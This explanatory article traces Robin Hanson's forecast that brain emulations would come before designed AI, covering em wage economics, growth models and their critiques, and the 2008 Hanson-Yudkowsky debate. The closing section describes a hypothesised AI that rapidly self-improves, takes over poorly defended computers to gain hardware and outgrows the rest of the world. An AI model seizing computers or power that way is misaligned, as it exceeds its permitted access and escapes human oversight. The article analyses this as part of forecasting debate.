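# Robin Hanson's forecast that brain emulation would come before human-level AI, and the dispute over it

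## Two routes to human-level machine intelligence

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making an intelligent machine by copying an existing mind. Technicians would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave as that person would. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. The older word for the running copy is "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em", short for emulation.

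In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson argued that ems might well arrive before programmers learned to design a machine with human abilities from scratch, since designing a mind could prove to be one of the hardest tasks people ever take on. He later based his forecast of a whole society on the emulation-first premise, which is that cheap ems will come before designed AI reaches human level. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, both concerned with the long-term risks of AI, mostly expected the opposite order, though many of them would have preferred Hanson's.

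"Human level" is a high bar here. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) defined a human-level machine for the respondents to their *Machine Intelligence Survey* as one that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

Neither camp thought that one route would rule out the other. Hanson expected designed AI to follow eventually and to end the era of ems. Anna Salamon of MIRI similarly argued, in a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, that if human researchers can design an AI, emulated researchers can design one faster. So the dispute was about which would come first, and the gap between the two might be rather short.

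### Why the order seemed to matter

Hanson started from the argument that as long as no designed machine can match a person, human labour stays valuable and most people keep working, however rich they become. Ems supply human labour that can be copied in a factory. If even a few capable ems are willing to be copied whenever the pay covers their needs, their numbers grow until wages fall towards subsistence level, which for an em is the cost of hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson contrasted this with a world of loyal human-level AIs, which he compared to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, leaving hardly any reason to work. Ordinary people stop living on their wages in both worlds, but in the em world the ems still hold jobs, earn pay and have wants of their own.

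The order also mattered because it would affect what the first human-level machines wanted. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that programmers can write a designed program's desires explicitly, whereas ems take theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". But ems would not necessarily preserve human values. Because ems can be copied quickly and their character is copied faithfully, Hanson expected Darwinian selection to become a strong force on values again. It would favour people who will work for little and who find life worth having even when it is hard or short.

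The writers at MIRI cared most about human survival. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argued that an intelligence with goals rearranges the world to suit them, that most large-scale rearrangements would kill us, and that the range of possible goals is much wider than the range found among animals. Designing a powerful AI that leaves human arrangements intact is therefore like threading a needle. Salamon described emulations as "a relatively known quantity" by comparison, but showed the audience a picture of marching soldiers to concede that human values have drawbacks too.

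### Running a brain without understanding it

Hanson usually explains why a brain could be copied before anyone knows how it works by comparing it to old software. Suppose a company depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. The company could watch the program, guess how it works, and write a new one that does the same things. Or it could write an emulator, which is software that makes a new computer look like the old one to the program. The old program then runs unchanged, and nobody needs to know how it works. In this comparison, designing an AI is like rewriting the program, and emulating a brain is like writing the emulator.

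For the brain, three technologies have to become good enough. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as the 2016 book, described them as follows:

- cheap, fast, parallel computers, and a lot of them;
- scans of particular human brains, with enough spatial and chemical detail to show which type of cell is where and what it connects to;
- a model of each type of brain cell that captures how the cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

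None of the three was ready, but Hanson thought all of them plausible within roughly a century. The cell models are the least familiar of the three. A scan records the brain at a single moment. To simulate what happens next, the software needs a rule that predicts each cell's behaviour from its current state and the signals it receives from its neighbours. That rule has to come from laboratory work on cells of the same type.

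Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of FHI gave the comparison a more exact form. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the institute's technical roadmap, they describe a system by a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, given inputs I, and yields outputs O through a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its inner workings also match, meaning that F is the same rule as f apart from a relabelling of the states. A program that had studied someone's letters and could write new ones in the same style would at best simulate the writer. An em would produce the letters by following the same steps as the writer's brain.

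No brain could pass this test if it were applied strictly. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. An em that met this standard would still diverge from its original, but only in ways that the original might have changed anyway.

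The comparison with software shows that one can copy a function without understanding it, but it is persuasive only up to a point. The logic of an old computer does not depend on the fine detail of its electric currents, so an emulator can reproduce the bits and ignore the electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they list it among their assumptions about the brain. Some physical systems lack it. For example, nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without following the small eddies too. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation would prove infeasible if the brain had no level at which the smaller details stop mattering.

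They also concede that the work requires some understanding of function, if only to decide which data to collect and to test whether a partial model behaves properly. Hanson had attached a similar condition to the argument in 1994, writing that a programmer who moves old software to a new machine need not understand how it works but must know the programming language. Programmers writing an ordinary emulator have a manual for the old processor, whereas neuroscientists have to work out the brain's equivalent cell type by cell type. When Horgan objected that scientists cannot explain brains, Hanson replied that explanation is a matter of degree, and that engineers have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain.

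### Hand-built AI and neuromorphic AI

Hand-built AI is human-level AI developed through ordinary computer science rather than by copying a brain. The term includes statistics and machine learning, so a person need not have written every rule. A language model trained on a large body of text counts as hand-built because its contents were not taken from a brain, even though its "neurons" were partly inspired by biology. Some writers call this approach "de novo AI", and Hanson sometimes calls it "the usual AI".

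Neuromorphic AI lies between the two routes. Its builders borrow principles from the brain, such as how a patch of cortex learns, without reproducing any individual's brain.

Each route would produce a different kind of contract lawyer, one of Hanson's favourite examples in 1994. To make an em contract lawyer, someone would scan a practising lawyer's brain and run the result. The em would know contract law because she does, and it would also remember her childhood, miss her husband and have views about pay. A hand-built contract lawyer would be a program that engineers had written or trained to draft and check contracts. It would have no such past, and its goals would come from its design and training. For a neuromorphic one, engineers would build a learning system on principles taken from neuroscience and then teach it the law. It might learn somewhat as a person does without being a copy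 of any particular person. According to the summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an AI built from only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

The boundary between an em and a neuromorphic AI is not sharp. A poor emulation might be humanlike without resembling any particular person, or it might do some human tasks but be alien in other respects. The research also overlaps, and Sandberg and Bostrom list neuromorphic engineering among the useful products of partial success at emulation. This overlap later became a main reason for doubting that emulation would come first, because anyone most of the way to an em would already have the parts for a neuromorphic AI.

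People who followed the subject were divided over the three types, and emulation was a respectable minority view at an FHI conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants there how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose emulation, 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one, related to the brain as planes are to birds. With so few answers, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating it with great caution because the respondents were self-selected.

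### The people in the dispute

Hanson came to economics from AI. He took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at Chicago, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and then earned a doctorate in social science at Caltech, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). His AI career matters to the argument because, in the 1994 paper, he bases his judgement that AI is hard on little more than "9 years of A.I. research", and he notes that many AI researchers disagree. He became an associate professor at George Mason University and was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

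MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, worked on how to design an AI with goals that are good for people, and on the possibility that an AI could rapidly improve itself. Salamon and Shulman did much of the institute's early thinking about emulation, and Luke Muehlhauser ran it in the years when it wrote most about whether emulation or AI would come first. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed FHI, a research centre at Oxford University that closed in 2024. Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience, was a researcher there.

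The two camps overlapped. Hanson belonged to one of the institutes whose writers disagreed with him. Yudkowsky contributed to Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and Shulman wrote guest posts for it. Hanson and Yudkowsky's long argument of 2008 took place in blog posts, which MIRI later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* on the web forum LessWrong, a member of the Singularity Institute described thousands of hours of conversation with FHI researchers and mentioned that Shulman had spent the past two weeks in Oxford working with them almost daily.

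The main and most careful technical study of emulation, the 2008 roadmap, also came from people at FHI who doubted that emulation would come first. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which Hanson attended, and it cites his 1994 paper for the economic stakes. Foresight Institute, in its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), knew of no comprehensive evaluation since the roadmap.

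### Forecast, preference and influence

Much of the debate conflated three separate questions: which route will reach human-level intelligence first, which would be better to have first, and whether anyone can influence the order.

Salamon's talk separates forecast from preference more clearly than most. Salamon thought our chances were probably better with emulation, partly because it could allow more time for safety work. Suppose the leading project in an arms race is four years ahead of the next, roughly the lead the United States had with the atomic bomb. If it has ems and enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed, its researchers get 4,000 years of subjective time, as the ems experience it, to work on safety. Salamon also reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) that in an informal poll at a workshop connected with the 2009 Singularity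 Summit, the vast majority thought emulation was the safer route to advanced AI.

Salamon felt least sure about influence. Progress in computing hardware is hard to speed up deliberately. More money could go into brain imaging or into computational neuroscience, which seemed the most likely bottleneck. But advances in all three would also speed up brain-like AI, and it was unclear whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more from the extra funding.

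Participants in a later workshop at the Singularity Institute, held after the 2011 Summit, expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation, according to passages quoted in the LessWrong thread. Their "current collective best guess" was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. When a reader asked whether the same reasoning also counted against speeding up hand-built AI, the institute's member replied that it did. It is therefore consistent to want emulation to come first, expect that it won't, and oppose funding the research that leads to it.

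In 1994 Hanson called the em scenario "rather likely". By the time of the book he set a lower bar for taking it seriously, telling Horgan that a scenario with even a one percent chance deserves a book of its own. He also told MIT IDE that he was describing the em world, not advocating it, so finding that world horrible is not a reason to think it won't come. The 1994 paper does favour faster work on uploading, but because Hanson worried that a delayed transition would be more sudden and more unequal, not because he wanted uploading to overtake AI.

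After both institutes' early work, researchers continued to discuss whether the order could be influenced. Sandberg and Allison Duettmann hosted Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) in Berkeley. By then many people in the field thought human-level AI might be close, and participants discussed whether neurotechnology could advance fast enough to change the order.

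## 1994 to 2008: Hanson's first case for emulation and its economics

Hanson wrote "If Uploads Come First" over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year as a graduate student in economics. He described its origins in a 2006 email debate with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked the article in a book. Hanson said that people who speculated about future technology usually knew physics or biology but very little social science, and that he wanted to try simple economic theory on the scenario he considered most important. He did some formal modelling a few years after the article, he added, but found that economists had little interest in it and put most of his effort elsewhere until he had tenure.

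### From hard AI to the first em

The article reaches the first commercial em in six steps, and Hanson supports some of them much better than others.

1. Designing a mind from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people will face. Hanson poses this as a "what if", so it is an assumption.
2. Computers become about as powerful as a brain well before anyone can program them with human-level intelligence. Here Hanson does offer an argument. Programmers in 1994 could do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first users could, so software goes on improving long after the hardware is ready. That shows that a lag is likely, but not how long it will be.
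3. Human labour stays valuable in the meantime. This follows from a standard economic model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and capital. Taking away the labour then removes much of the output, however good the tools are.
4. Neuroscientists find a good enough model of each small brain unit, such as a synapse or a cell, while they are still ignorant of the brain's larger organisation. Hanson argues that such models must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. He only assumes that scientists will find them in time.
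5. Technicians learn to take a brain apart and record every unit, its internal state and its connections. Hanson assumes this too, and refers readers to a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle on whether it was feasible.
6. Investors pay for it. Even with crude fingers and eyes, an em could write novels or do mathematics, so whoever funds the first ones stands to make a lot of money.

Steps 4 and 5 would be enough to produce a mind for the same reason that programmers can port old software to a new machine without understanding it. The unit models are like the programming language, and the scan is like the program's text. Hanson expected failures along the way, such as models that went mad because they got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong.

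Given accurate unit models and an accurate scan, the conclusion is hard to dispute. But the porting argument gives no reason to think that the models and the scan will arrive before hand-built AI. That claim rests entirely on the first step. There is also some tension between the first step and the fourth. Hanson thinks AI may be hard partly because progress in understanding the brain is slow, yet emulation needs neuroscientists to understand every relevant kind of brain unit. These views are consistent only if the small units are much easier to understand than the organisation of the whole. He also compares emulation only with programming a mind directly, but the makers of a machine that learned its abilities from data might not need to understand those abilities either.

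### Why copying lowers wages

The economic part of the article is more rigorous. It starts with an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about there being more people like her, and she would keep her spouse, job and possessions, so the copy would start without them. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

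She may agree even if nobody gives the copy anything. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body, repay the loan out of its earnings, and still prefer existing to not existing. The lowest wage at which she accepts a copy is therefore

w = r + e + m

where r is the yearly loan repayment, e is the yearly cost of energy and cooling, and m is the least that a copy must have left over for her to think its life worthwhile.

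These numbers are invented. Suppose 10,000 human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each. A brain and body for an em cost $30,000, which a lender finances for $4,000 a year over ten years, at an interest rate of about 5.6%. Energy and cooling cost another $1,000 a year. Our lawyer wants each copy to have at least $3,000 a year left after these expenses, so the lowest wage she would accept for a copy is $8,000. At the going wage, each copy would earn $92,000 a year more than that minimum, so she keeps agreeing to more copies.

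As the copies take work, the wage falls. If clients employ twice as many lawyers each time the wage halves, they employ 125,000 when it reaches $8,000. At that wage, she stops agreeing to be copied. Nearly all of the 125,000 are copies of her, because the human lawyers cannot live on $8,000 and have left the profession. Other ems may refuse to be copied for less than $50,000, but their refusal doesn't affect the wage. Hanson assumes only that there are too many willing ems for them to conspire to keep their wages up.

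If a second, equally good lawyer is content with $1,000 left over, her minimum is $6,000, so her copies get all the new work and the wage falls again. The first lawyer's copies still owe their lenders $4,000 a year and now have only $1,000 left over, less than she would have accepted for them. Lenders also face a risk, and Hanson remarks that such a loan might be more like a joint investment. With these numbers the subsistence wage is $5,000, and wages cannot stay below it for long.

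Hanson expected all this to take time. People learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and at first most colleagues would be human. Ems without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. Where no em knew a trade, someone would have to train one and would want to recover the cost, as a software company does by charging more for a program than it costs to make another copy. A clan, meaning all the ems copied from one person, might also decide centrally how many copies to allow. This weakens the result somewhat, since a clan with a rare skill could keep its wages up by limiting its numbers until a rival clan learned the skill.

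### How wealth can rise while wages fall

Hanson uses "total wealth" to mean the market value of all capital, including land, buildings, company shares and people's ability to earn. Cheap ems reduce what ordinary people can earn, but they also increase what the economy can produce.

The invented example shows how the gains can exceed the losses. The human lawyers lose at most $1 billion a year in pay. Clients still spend $1 billion a year but get 12.5 times as much legal work. Under the assumed demand, the extra work is worth about $2.5 billion a year to them, so they could compensate the lawyers in full and still be better off.

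If wages fall in every trade, the gains go to people who own assets. Hanson wrote that most humans would get richer if they held a mixed portfolio, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, and if a large enough part of em wages went to repaying those loans. He advised readers to invest in mutual funds and real estate and to look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages. He also saw that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix their mistake. In that case, he thought taxing ems to compensate the losers would be better than banning copying, though he noted that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person.

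*If Uploads Come First* therefore claims only that almost everyone could gain, not that they will. Hanson conceded that political systems have often failed to find such bargains. A later blog post, *What the Future Holds*, states his view more plainly: humans continue to live well above subsistence, while machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to cover their upkeep.

### Selection among copies

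The wage derivation takes people's values as given. Few people today would agree to work for bare subsistence, so if values never changed, wages might stop falling above that level. Hanson expected values to change because copying would make natural selection much stronger.

This kind of selection is slow among humans. Wealth per person has been rising for only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, and children pick up many of their values from people other than their parents. An em's copy has exactly the same values as the original and can start work immediately. If one lawyer in a thousand is willing to work for $6,000, her values can become the most common in the profession as fast as factories can make the hardware for her copies. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, whose copies are the most likely to repay.

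In the long run, Hanson expected selection to favour ems who earn the highest long-term financial return for their own line of copies. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of the wealth. Ems who copy themselves for pleasure would multiply for a while and then fall behind. He therefore expected ems to give up whatever did not help their productivity, but not to become as poor as possible. Raising children would be one such luxury, because copying a trained adult is cheaper. Attitudes to death would also change. An em who makes a copy for a risky venture, knowing that the copy will probably run out of money and lose its hardware, might come to see its end as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party.

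The early part of this process needs very little evolution, because it only selects among people who already differ a lot in how they feel about hard work and long odds. Once copies of the least demanding people have filled the market, further change requires new variation, and exact copying produces hardly any. Hanson acknowledged that from then on values could evolve only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. His forecast that most ems would descend from a few unusually willing people is therefore better supported than his forecast of what their values would eventually become.

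### Could laws keep wages up?

Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and accused Hanson of ignoring what governments can do about wages. Minimum-wage laws, limits on working hours and collective bargaining have protected human workers. Hughes also favoured controls on copying because, he argued, only existing people have rights.

Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising em wages to more than ten times the unregulated level. In his example, running an em costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. John Smith, an em, wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. If he obeys the law, he pays $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an em efficiently, and every country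 would have to take part.

Hanson and Hughes agreed that effective limits would need global governance. Hughes thought that better information technology could make enforcement cheap enough, and he did not accept difficulty as a reason to give up on law. The strong temptation to evade limits supports Hanson, but his example doesn't estimate what concealment would cost. Large numbers of ems would use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, which might make them easier to find than he suggests. Hanson defended the 1994 article as a baseline, because economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first and then add policies. On that reading, his forecast of a fall to subsistence applies to a world that permits copying.

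Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about whom to help. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor in general, while Hanson first wanted to know which groups counted as poor. A clan with a million members might be very rich in total while each copy is poor, and humans would have far higher incomes than ems but also far higher living costs.

### Machines that replace workers

Hanson wrote little in the 1994 article about how fast the em economy would grow, and at first he was cautious about it. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, doubted that any single technology could soon bring explosive growth. Investors fund the best projects first, so the market rate of return depends on the worst project they still think worth funding. To raise that return a lot, a technology has to improve nearly every kind of capital, because otherwise bottlenecks limit its effect. Free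 electricity generation, for example, would change little in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for transporting the power. Historical trends suggested that the accumulation of new technologies might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half.

Labour is an obvious candidate for something that improves almost everything, since nearly all production uses it. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from September 1998, put machine labour into a standard growth model:

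Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. K is capital such as factories and training, and M is ordinary computers. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by α percent. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines that can do a human's job, U.

Ordinary computers raise wages because they complement workers, whereas the machines in U lower wages by replacing workers. While the machines in U cost too much, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep buying them until a machine worker earns only what it costs to own. After that, everyone's wage falls with the price of computers. The contract lawyer example works the same way, with a lender in place of the investors.

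Write a for the growth rate of general technology, h for that of the human population, and c for the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth in output is then

before machine labour: g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

with machine labour: g = (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson chose what he called conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% a year and computer prices halving every two years, which makes c about 35%. The first formula gives 4.3% growth a year, which doubles the economy every 16 years. The second gives 45%, which doubles it every 18 months, while wages halve every two years and the number of machine workers doubles in a little over ten months.

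Almost all of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. Before the change, these prices affect growth only through ordinary computers, and their weight in the formula is 0.02. Afterwards they also set the cost of labour, and their weight rises to 0.27. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the formula would give about 25% growth and a doubling time of nearly three years. That is still far faster than anything in history, but much slower than doubling every 18 months.

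Hanson tried several variations. In one, customers insist on human service in some jobs, so human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. The economy would then double every 27 months, and human wages would rise with it. In another, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the least advantage. Machines could still go from a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in about four years if humans are three times better, relative to computers, at the job three-quarters of the way up the scale of human advantage than at the job a quarter of the way up. This assumes that output per person is already growing by 22% a year.

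The model leaves out some things that would slow growth. In it, new machines appear as soon as someone pays for them, nothing wears out, and scarce resources enter only through diminishing returns. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. It lists regulation and physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions.

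The formulas are the same whether the machine workers are ems or hand-built AI. The case for rapid growth and falling wages therefore does not depend on emulation coming first, and it does not support that forecast.

### Growth as a sequence of modes

Hanson also looked for a pattern in the past. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to do this with economic output, not just population, over so long a period. He treated history as a few long eras, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In each era a new way of life starts small, grows faster than the old economy around it, and eventually dominates.

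To combine an old mode x with a new mode y, he used

C = (x^k + y^k)^(1/k)

where k controls how sharply one takes over from the other. A large k makes the switch sudden and a small one makes it gradual. The fit gave k = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and k = 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming and helped it. In the May 2000 revision of the paper, the doubling times in this preferred model are as follows.

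| What grows | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson extrapolated the next mode's doubling time by dividing industry's 6.3 years by each of the factors in the last column (150, 250 and 140), which gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode would begin, he assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. By one way of counting, the two earlier economic modes put the transition in 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed, while the growth of brains put it in 2072. Another way of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

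He brought the two lines of work together for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Past transitions, he wrote, had made economic growth 60 to 250 times faster, and another might cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He thought very few inventions could do that. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output, whereas about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He therefore considered human-level machines the leading candidate, and guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of building them within a century.

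For this audience he described jobs as a landscape with the sea rising over it. Machines do the jobs under water, and humans do those on dry land. As machines improve, the water covers a few more jobs, which makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. But if much of the land is a wide plateau, a small further rise floods most of it at once. Hanson expected ems to cause such a flood, because their relative abilities on most tasks would be close to a human's. A hand-built AI might be very good at some jobs and very bad at others, in which case it would replace human workers more gradually.

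He gave three reasons why growth would accelerate after the flood: factories can make workers faster than parents and schools can, the cost of a worker falls as fast as the cost of computing, and a larger computer industry finds improvements sooner. These reasons could support a doubling time of months or a year or two, as in the 1998 model, but the figure of weeks comes only from the historical pattern.

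### How much the pattern can bear

The human economy has been through two of these transitions. The third speed-up in the table compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of human output, which Hanson wrote are not directly comparable. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is just the spread of three past values, so we can infer little from it about how far a fourth might differ. The hunting figure is especially weak, since it relies on two rough population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC.

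The result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson fitted a second model, a plain sum of four growth terms, to the same 54 data points. It fit almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It splits the industrial era into a mode that doubles every 58 years and another that doubles every 15, so its most recent speed-ups are only about fifteenfold and fourfold. Extrapolating from this second model gives a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the other model partly because the 58-year mode was hard to interpret.

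His forecasts changed as he refitted the data. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list in June, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. By September his median estimate was one to two years, with the change starting around 2025, but that date has passed without it. In 2000 he estimated about two weeks, and in a 2004 passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he estimated seven to sixteen days.

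Much of the difference comes from the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years. The preferred model explains the gap by supposing that the industrial transition was still under way, and *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson's 2004 essay, described the economy as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. The 2008 article relies on the same figure without mentioning it. Hanson's stated range of roughly a week to a month requires a starting point of about six years, because dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months.

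The fitted values for this part of the model imply that the economy's doubling time should have been about 14 years in 2000 and 12.5 years by 2020. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Growth was slower than the model required and showed no sign of approaching a six-year doubling time. Hanson had run a similar check by fitting both models to data up to 1900 only. The four-term model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

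Roodman, who modelled the same long history for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that Hanson offers no theory of why there should be modes. Taken literally, the sum of exponentials means that farming and industry already existed in tiny amounts among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate. Hanson did suggest that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reached a certain size, but his equations do not include this. *A note on historical economic growth* similarly finds no very strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern, though it accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

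Roodman's own model has no separate eras. The growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, because more people and more wealth produce more ideas. If output is y, its growth rate is roughly s·y^B, and any B above zero means growth keeps accelerating. Using data back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model is projected forward, output goes to infinity, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but sees it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In this model, as in Hanson's, a great acceleration this century would fit the long record. But because the model has no jumps between modes, it provides no typical jump to project, and so no reason to expect a doubling time of two weeks in particular.

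## 2008 to 2011: Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman on whether one group would take over

Hanson used growth curves to estimate how fast the world economy might grow after the next transition, but not who would own the new wealth. He and Yudkowsky argued about that on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each improvement helps produce the next. Yudkowsky feared a sudden, local one in which a single AI outgrows the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom".

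Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that hand-built AI and emulation were feasible, and that some people should work on making machine intelligence friendly. They differed modestly over which route would come first. Their main disagreement was about the chance that one hand-built AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

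A later retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Hanson as expecting various people to improve various technologies gradually, over decades or centuries. It is right that he expected many people to contribute, but misleading about the speed, since he thought the economy might come to double every month or so. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how widely the gains would spread than about how fast they would come.

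### Why one AI might pull away

Yudkowsky began with optimization, which he defined as the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random almost never produces something that drives, so whatever can produce cars is a powerful optimizer. For most of the history of life, the main optimizer was natural selection. It produced brains, but the brains did not change how natural selection works. Human brains then produced science and technology, but nobody has rewritten the human brain. In both cases the products kept improving while the optimizer stayed roughly the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because each improvement would also make the optimizer better.

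He expressed the change as a switch from one equation to another:

y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y)

Here y is what the process has achieved by time t. In the second equation, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. A bond is the simplest case. If you put $1,000 into a bond at 5% and spend the interest, you collect $2,500 over fifty years. If you reinvest it, you collect about $10,500.

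Feedback of this kind can also die out. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In the first self-sustaining pile, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. With k at 0.9994, the reaction would have faded away. Yudkowsky expected that self-improving AIs would similarly either stall or explode. One of his examples of stalling was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can speed itself up once, but then has no further improvements to make. Another was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb until it ran out of useful revisions.

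In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that had stopped improving might start improving again if it got more hardware. The brains of our ancestors grew about fivefold over five million years, he wrote, whereas a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes by renting it or taking over poorly defended computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made the AI only ten times better at finding improvements, every later improvement to its software would apply to the whole enlarged system.

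He admitted that no mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff, and several readers thought this undermined his conclusion. One pointed out that the growth equation for the bond, dy/dt = m·y, works for any value of m, so it sets no boundary between slow and fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that the speeds people could keep up with are a tiny part of the possible range, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe. His answer relies on an AI's speed being equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, but human programmers would do the early work at human speed, and the AI would depend on the human economy for parts for some time. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky wrote that most AIs would not take off, and Hanson replied that it was an open question which ones would.

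Yudkowsky also had to explain why other AIs would not share in the gains. He argued that AIs with different designs store what they learn in incompatible forms, so it is easier for one to relearn something than to buy it from another. AI projects at the time did mostly write their own code and borrow little from each other.

### Why the gains might spread

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to keep them to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought few investors would believe this plan. The closest historical case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood before almost anyone else that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Yet he lost most of his funding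 in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

In reply, Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25%, which is much more likely to lead to the next improvement. Most of the work in Engelbart's laboratory was done by brains that nobody could redesign. This argument explains the Engelbart case well, but it also implies that an AI would have to do most of its own research before it could pull away in a foom. A project that produces only 1% of the progress it uses gains just 0.5% from a 50% improvement in its own research.
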